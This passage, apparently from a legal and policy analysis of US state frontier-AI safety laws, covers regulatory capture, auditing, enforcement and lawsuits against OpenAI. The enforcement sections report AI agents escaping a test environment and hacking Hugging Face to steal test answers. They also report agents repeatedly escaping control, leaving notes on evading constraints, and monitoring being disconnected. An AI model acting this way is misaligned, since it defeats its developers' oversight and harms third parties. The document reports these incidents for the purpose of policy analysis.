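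Most of this effort targeted legislators, and a donation does not prove that it changed a politician's position. Donations could affect rulemaking more directly in Colorado than in New York, because Colorado's voters elect the person who writes the rules. In New York, a donor would have to influence the governor, whose administration includes DIGIT, and DIGIT's staff would still have to write the rule.

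Elections subject an attorney general to pressure from publicity as well as from money. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that federal mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. An elected enforcer might likewise write strict rules for a chatbot that has been in the news and neglect the dull question of how developers count training operations. But publicity also protects the public. In 1980, after national coverage of the contaminated neighbourhood of Love Canal, Congress passed a law on cleaning up toxic waste over the chemical industry's strong objections. Companies also have a harder time quietly winning over an enforcer who cares about headlines.

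### Rules that large companies can afford

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because it costs their smaller competitors more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can afford the required tests far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 banking reforms led many small banks to close. The rules may still be good, since untested drugs are dangerous.

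The same thing could happen with AI audits. If the yearly outside audit in Illinois costs $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4 percent of it on the audit, while one with $50 billion spends 0.004 percent. The revenue threshold prevents the worst cases. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to spend a tenth of it on the audit, but it is exempt.

The exemption fits Stigler's argument that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. His example was the federal quotas for importing oil, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 percent. California's legislature likewise raised the revenue threshold for the larger duties before it passed SB 53.

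The frontier laws fit the suspicion about large companies in one respect, because they require some practices those companies had already adopted. New York's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, and Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would hold competitors to what Anthropic was already doing. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case, a federal limit on cotton dust in factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit may have survived because changing any federal rule is hard, or because the public supported it.

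Their caution seems right for SB 53 too. A law that only makes companies keep doing what they already do may be too weak, but that doesn't mean it shuts out rivals. The suspicion that it does would be stronger if a large developer asked DIGIT for an expensive reporting rule that matched only its own internal system.

### New York's funding, secrecy and research centre

Large developers pay for DIGIT, but this gives them little leverage over it. The state sets the payment and makes it compulsory, so a developer that dislikes a rule cannot withhold its share. A company also cannot shrink the budget by leaving New York, because the department divides the whole cost among the developers. If four companies share $6 million equally and one leaves, the other three each pay $2 million instead of $1.5 million. Industry funding would be much more dangerous if developers could choose between regulators,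 since each regulator would then have a reason to be lenient. There is still the ordinary risk that companies will lobby the governor or the legislature to keep DIGIT small so that they pay less.

The act's weaker point is secrecy. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, the state's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents or developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. There is good reason for this, since a report on how somebody stole a model's weights could help another thief. But outsiders such as journalists and campaign groups will see only the anonymised totals in DIGIT's yearly report, so they will not be able to tell if DIGIT accepts a vague explanation of a serious incident.

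The act partly makes up for this by directing DIGIT to consider passing the reports to the attorney general, who is independent of the governor. The exemption also does not cover a developer's letters about a proposed rule, so anyone can request those under the public records law, subject to its usual exceptions.

Outside expertise may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The center's funding consists of a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to the governor's office (*Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026), so the donors have provided about 55 percent. Tom Secunda, who leads the donor group, is a Binghamton graduate and a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg.

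Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that more than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks. They will use Empire AI, the state's shared computing project for research. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor's office calls the testing "independent" and says the centre will also train AI safety experts.

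The RAISE Act does not mention the centre or give it any official role. Its researchers can read and criticise a published framework, as anyone can. They cannot demand an unredacted copy or an unreleased model, and DIGIT does not have to act on what they find. The centre can be a useful critic at most, unless DIGIT hires it or the legislature gives it more power.

Luigi Zingales argued in Moss and Carpenter's book that an industry can influence regulators indirectly, by influencing the academics they rely on. That concern applies to the centre, though less because of the $30 million gift than because of the money and access it will need later. The governor's office calls the gift "seed funding", so the centre will presumably have to raise more, and frontier developers are among the richest possible donors. Researchers who want to test a model before its release will also need the developer's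 goodwill, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next. The centre could reduce both problems by turning down money from the companies it evaluates and publishing the terms on which they give it access.

The state also has its own interests. *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026), a commentary published by the local news outlet Hell Gate the day after the launch, calls the state's position an "uneasy honeytrap dynamic". A governor who wants AI companies to bring jobs to New York may hesitate to approve a rule they dislike, even if none of them lobbies against it.

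### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to log meetings. The EPA's logs made it possible to discover that the agency averaged 84 contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. New York already requires state agencies to record in a public database who meets with them in person about a proposed rule. DIGIT could go further and publish every substantive call, email and draft text from a developer within, say, two weeks. Companies might then say less, but they would still have to supply the facts they wanted the rule to reflect.

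Logging meetings does not change who attends them, however. The White House office that reviews federal rules publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* found that 65 percent of participants came from regulated industries and 12 percent from public-interest groups. Rules discussed at these meetings were 29 percent more likely to change. The center is a campaign group, and people presumably ask for meetings about the rules they most expect to change, so the 29 percent figure may overstate the meetings' effect.

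Agencies normally publish comments and answer them already, which forces them to give reasons but can also help the side that writes more. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues that courts expect agencies to answer detailed comments, which mostly come from regulated companies. An agency that has to answer 35 technical letters from industry and two general ones from campaigners will spend its time on the industry letters. DIGIT could reduce this advantage by asking specific questions that a layperson can answer and by explaining which commenter prompted each change. Those explanations would also spare later researchers the guesswork in the air-pollution study.

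Paying for public-interest participation deals with the imbalance directly. In a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, Daniel Schwarcz found that consumer representatives work best when they have a common purpose, expertise and a recognised claim to speak for consumers. A grant of $300,000 a year could pay for one or two specialists to read drafts and meet DIGIT's staff, and would add 5 percent to a $6 million budget. The legislature would probably have to authorise the grant, because developers' payments cover only the cost of administering the act. Officials might also choose agreeable groups, so somebody other than DIGIT should award the money.

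Such groups also need allies. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A joint letter from a hospital association, a security firm and a consumer group might achieve more than three separate ones. It also describes Rachel Augustine Potter's finding that agencies under pressure from interest groups sometimes propose complicated rules and keep the timetable short. These tactics may protect a rule from lobbyists, but they shut out small public-interest groups even more, so a state should not rely on them.

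Limits on officials moving to industry jobs should be narrow. New York bars former state employees for two years from appearing before their old agency or taking pay for work on any matter before it, even behind the scenes. It also permanently bars them from working on particular matters they handled in office. Colorado's constitution bars former statewide officials from paid lobbying of their elected counterparts for two years. Under either state's rules, an official can still go straight to a job at an AI company if the work stays within these limits, so the hope of such a job can affect decisions in office. A waiting period of six months or a year would weaken that influence on senior staff who write the rules. A much longer one would discourage good engineers from joining the state and make the office even more dependent on companies' information.

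In-house experts would probably help most, because they reduce the agency's need to take a company's word. Moss and Carpenter describe Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three federal health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise and had kept more independence from the industries they regulated. With four or five engineers who can run safety tests, DIGIT could check a developer's claim that a proposed test is impossible. One of them could also act as the internal "devil's advocate" that Kwak suggests and argue against each concession before DIGIT makes it.

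Review dates require an agency to justify a rule again after a few years, when it has evidence of how the rule has worked. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, also in the book that Carpenter and Moss edited, argue that reviewing old rules makes capture more expensive because a company has to win more than once. But public-interest groups also have to win more than once, with much less money. A review after two or three years makes sense for a rule on AI reporting because the technology changes so fast, provided the old rule stays in force until DIGIT replaces it. If the rule expired automatically, developers could get rid of it just by delaying its replacement.

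## Detecting violations and bringing a case

An attorney general can collect a penalty only after learning of a violation, gathering evidence, and winning a judgment or a settlement. By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, the only one of the five statutes whose duties had begun. States had instead sued OpenAI under older laws on business practices and public nuisances.

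### How a state finds out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI did not notice, and it worked out that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states.

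The frontier laws rely mainly on developers to report their own incidents, which does not work when a developer is unaware of one. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline than one with good monitoring. The company with poor monitoring could still face a penalty if it did less monitoring than its framework promised.

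DIGIT must also set up a way for members of the public, including victims and bystanders, to report critical safety incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could use it. But the New York State Senate's text only requires DIGIT to review reports from developers and doesn't require it to review those from the public.

Employees are the most likely source of information that a company hides. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their reports. Other employees who discover a concealed incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law.

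Outsiders can check what a company publishes. Finding that a framework is missing from a website takes a few minutes, and comparing a framework with a new model's report takes perhaps a few days. But outsiders cannot see whether the company ran the tests the report describes.

### From a subpoena to a judgment

Attorneys general usually begin by telling the company to keep its records. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI on August 3 listed eleven categories of material, including internal reviews of the intrusion and any earlier complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could punish the company for losing any of it. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had gone wrong. Such a letter has little force by itself because only a court can order a company to stop.

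The next step is an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony before a lawsuit is filed. California served one on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Reports of a widening federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers had appeared the day before (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

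California sued about seven weeks later. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, a developer can slow an investigation considerably just by answering narrowly. The state can then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or sue and demand the evidence under the court's supervision.

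During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The attorney general might never have learned this from SB 53's incident reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services.

In court, the state has to prove a violation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely than not occurred. New York's act lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. This defence would matter more in a damages case than in a penalty case, because a developer can be penalised for reporting an incident late even if someone else caused it.

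Most such cases probably end in a settlement, because the company wants to keep its internal messages out of a trial and the state wants to avoid years of appeals. A settlement can also include promises that the penalty clause does not let a judge impose, such as accepting an outside monitor. But when a case settles, no judge explains what the law requires. This matters in California because no official there has general power to clarify the law by writing rules.

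New York's attorney general may have a stronger remedy than the $1 million penalty. Executive Law section 63(12) lets the office seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. A developer that repeatedly ignored its framework might therefore face an order to stop. The office has not yet tested this because the act's duties begin in January.

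### Judging a company by its own text

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework required special safeguards for such models to prevent behaviour like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

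OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said the model lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

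The choice between the two readings would largely decide a lawsuit.

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy |
| What the state must prove | The safeguards were missing | The safeguards were missing and the model had long-range autonomy |
| Where the evidence on the trigger is | In OpenAI's public statements | Mostly in OpenAI's internal tests |

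Proving autonomy would be difficult. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own safety experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability. But the state carries the burden of proof, so uncertainty helps the defendant.

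Judges often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. There is a strong argument for doing the same here, because the developer chose the words, could have changed them before the release, and is the only party that benefits if they are unclear. OpenAI could answer that a penalty is different from a contract dispute, and that nobody should be penalized for breaking a rule with two reasonable meanings. That objection normally protects people from unclear rules written by the state, so it deserves less weight when the company drafted the rule itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous.

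In both California and New York, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI therefore had to publish a modified framework if its safety report changed the framework's meaning, but not if the report only clarified what the framework had always meant. If the meaning did change, the old version arguably still applied on the day of the release.

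California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it at any time.

That freedom also gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer writes that it will "apply safeguards proportionate to the risk", and another writes that it will not release a high-risk model until two outside teams have each spent ten days trying to defeat its safeguards. The state can prove that the second developer broke its promise by using the dates of the two tests. Proving that the first did so requires an expert to testify about what was proportionate, and the developer will bring an expert who disagrees. The more careful company is therefore more likely to be punished, which raises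 its expected penalty.

The main legal protection against vague promises is the requirement that a framework describe the company's practices "in detail". A framework with almost no detail might not comply, and publishing one would then itself be a violation. DIGIT could strengthen this requirement by issuing a rule with examples. In California, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a framework lacked enough detail, and would do best to start with one so vague that no expert could defend it.

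### What Illinois's auditors add

An auditor of the kind Illinois will require from 2028 could have resolved some of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. With access to OpenAI's unredacted documents, the auditor could check which safeguards the company had used, which autonomy tests it had run, and whether its staff had interpreted the framework the same way before and after the release. A January email with the line "the safeguards apply to this model" would be very strong evidence. A watchdog group could not get such an email, and an attorney general would first need a reason to investigate.

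The audit also makes violations harder to hide. A developer that skipped a promised test can now stay silent and hope that no employee reports it. In Illinois, it would also have to mislead an outside auditor who asks about it every year. The published audit summary would give the attorneys general of California and New York a lead too, since the developer will probably use the same framework in all three states.

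But an auditor measures the company against its own promises, so a company with a vague framework will easily pass. Because audits are yearly, the findings may come many months after a model's release. A clean report could also help a developer argue in court that an independent expert had found nothing wrong.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit although it was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others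 repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

Illinois's ban on financial interests covers only part of what the Gujarat experiment changed. Assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a common fund would cover more, and New York already collects money from developers in a similar way. AI audits would still be harder to check than pollution audits, because a second auditor cannot simply measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the readings.

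### Would New York have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion?

The RAISE Act does not apply to an event in July 2026, because its duties start on January 1, 2027. If the same thing happened after that date, a developer would have to report it only if it met one of four definitions of a critical safety incident.

| Definition in the act | The July intrusion | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
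| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | The right kind of behaviour, but far too little reported damage | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
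| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | No injury necessary; depends on whether the agents used deception | Arguable |

The second definition partly fits the intrusion. A catastrophic risk must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, and the intrusion involved two of them, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But it lacked the required scale, as nobody has reported losses near the $1 billion threshold, even though property includes intangible property and stolen or corrupted data would therefore count. A prosecutor could argue that the intrusion was a small harm from a risk that might have been catastrophic. That argument is hard to accept because the act uses the word "materialization", and no catastrophe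 happened.

The fourth definition requires neither injury nor property damage. Two of its three parts favour reporting. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. Agents that can attack another company for days without their developer noticing also seem to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, although OpenAI could reply that its released models have safeguards the tested ones lacked.

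Deception is difficult to establish because the agents escaped through a software flaw, and exploiting a flaw is not in itself deceptive. The definition would fit much better if they also disguised their activity so that OpenAI's monitoring would miss it. The attorneys general cited press reports of earlier incidents in which an agent left notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints, and in which somebody or something had disconnected monitoring systems. Those events might qualify even if the intrusion does not.

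California uses almost the same definitions, and the state concluded that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He has a good case on this point. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a critical failure of controls or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if no one was injured.

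OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in August, after lobbying against the bill the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. But reporting an escape from a test environment would cost very little compared with building a frontier model, so requiring it is unlikely to keep many competitors out.

New York might be able to close the gap without a new law. DIGIT cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, but it could probably add a duty to report every loss of control outside a sealed test environment, even when no injury or deception is involved. Such a rule would have covered the July intrusion, and probably some of the other incidents that OpenAI disclosed to California only after an investigation began.

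### California's case under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

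The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53's cap is 400 times as high, but a court could count many more violations under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI misled a million Californians about its safety practices and a court counted one violation per person, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. If the court instead counted one violation per misleading statement, ten statements would bring at most $25,000. The law also covers practices that break other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

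The nuisance claim is less certain but potentially more useful. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as safe streets or clean water. The state has to convince a judge that repeated escapes by AI agents threaten the general public, and OpenAI can argue that the July intrusion harmed only one company. If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger, which might mean changing how it tests models. Nuisance cases can be expensive for defendants, but they can also take years. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a nuisance case by California cities and counties over lead paint that had begun in 2000.

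An order to stop unsafe testing would deter OpenAI far more than one $1 million penalty, but SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for such an order. The older laws do not define safe testing, so the judge would have to define it with help from experts on both sides. Under SB 53, the company's framework at least serves as a written standard. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and if those policies were part of the published framework, the same facts could support a penalty under SB 53.

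### The eight states' suits

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI said it has protections for different ages that many competitors lack and is working with experts on more. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reported that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws.

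Florida had brought a similar case in June. Its Department of Legal Affairs also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. None of the frontier laws' penalty clauses would allow this, because they apply only to the developer.

Each state's consumer law sets its own maximum penalty. The table compares four of them with the $1 million cap for a first violation under the RAISE Act.

| State | Maximum per violation | Violations needed to reach $1 million |
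|---|---|---|
| Iowa | $40,000 | 25 |
| Arizona | $10,000, if wilful | 100 |
| Idaho | $5,000 | 200 |
| Nebraska | $2,000 | 500 |

The maximum penalties per violation are small, but ChatGPT has so many users that the totals could be very large. If Arizona proved a wilful violation for each of 50,000 residents, OpenAI could owe up to $500 million. Iowa's law has the highest maximum per violation, but the state cannot count the same course of conduct again for each person it affected. How a court counts violations is therefore likely to matter more than the amount per violation, as it did in the tobacco case.

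Settlements with the social media company Meta suggest how much states can win. The states suing OpenAI are following a consumer protection strategy that had won $942 million from Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports a separate $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which Meta had agreed to before the October suits. A prosecutor using the RAISE Act would need thousands of violations to reach $18 billion. But Meta faced 42 attorneys general in 2023 and had a long record of harm to children, so its settlements probably overstate what eight states at the start of a case could win.

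Consumer protection law also has limits that the frontier laws do not. It works best when a business has misled its customers or sold them something harmful. A developer that fails to write a safety framework and says nothing about it has not lied to its customers, and one that hides a report from a state agency has deceived only the agency. These suits may well make OpenAI more careful with teenagers, but they give it little extra reason to assess whether its next model could help someone build a biological weapon.

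### New York's new unit, and a warning from New York City

New York's attorney general announced an AI unit on November 19, 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act's duties begin. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting residents' safety and privacy from AI harms. The unit will also enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes. DIGIT will read the incident reports and the new unit will bring the cases, giving New York more staff dedicated to its frontier law than most states could provide. How well the two work together will depend partly on how many reports DIGIT chooses to pass on.

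New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a disclosure law can fail when nobody looks for violations. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must obtain an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so an employer that ignored the audit requirement for 30 days could owe up to $44,000.

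In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, or about 5 percent and 3 percent. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer does not have to post either document if it does not use such a tool, or if it decides that its tool does not play a large enough part in decisions. Under the city's rules, a score generally counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

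The New York State Comptroller (2025) then audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, and published *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that December. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved. Those who tried to complain might not have succeeded, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

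If all 17 were real violations, the city had caught about one in seventeen of the violations among the employers it reviewed, and it had barely looked at other employers. Raising the fine would have changed little. The agency needed staff who checked employers' websites without waiting for complaints and who could require employers to explain how they used their software.

Colorado is the state most at risk of repeating this. Its automated-decision law also lets employers decide privately whether their software influenced a decision enough for the law to apply. The presumption in Colorado's rules makes the employer produce the evidence, but only once an investigation has begun, and an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to complain. The attorney general could send short questionnaires to a random sample of large employers and landlords each year, which would cost little and catch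 some violators who didn't expect to be checked.

The frontier laws are easier to enforce because they cover so few companies. One official could check every large developer's website in a day. Enforcement problems like those under Local Law 144 are more likely with duties that companies carry out of public view, such as reporting incidents or following a framework during internal tests.

### The threat of federal preemption

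Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides a state one. Technology companies and the Trump administration have sought it for AI since 2025. The Senate rejected one attempt that July, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Department of Commerce to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed federal regulators to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. It called for a proposal to Congress that would not affect child safety laws.

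The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, or an agency can do so by issuing a regulation under a power that Congress gave it. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, and the Justice Department sought such a ruling when it joined xAI in challenging Colorado's 2024 act.

The most serious constitutional argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act is probably that they violate free speech. The order singled out laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer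 could make the same argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would answer that it is asking for facts about a product's dangers, as it does with warning labels, and courts are much more willing to allow such requirements. The state's position seems stronger for incident reports and test results than for a developer's general opinions about which risks matter.

Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. A broad AI bill was still pending in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In "The strongest AI bills yet", Transformer (December 2026) counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI and found that none would override stronger state laws. Trump has set out a safety framework under which companies regulate themselves, and Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt it. The framework is voluntary,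 so it does not displace any state duty.

The threat of a federal override can still weaken enforcement before Congress passes anything. A developer that expects Congress to override a state law next year has a reason to delay compliance and drag out an investigation, and an attorney general with a small staff may hesitate to spend two years on a case that a federal statute could end. General consumer protection laws are less at risk than laws written for AI because they apply to every business. The executive order's proposal to Congress was also meant to exempt child safety, so the eight states' claims about teenagers are more likely to survive a federal law than a $1 million penalty for a missing safety framework.
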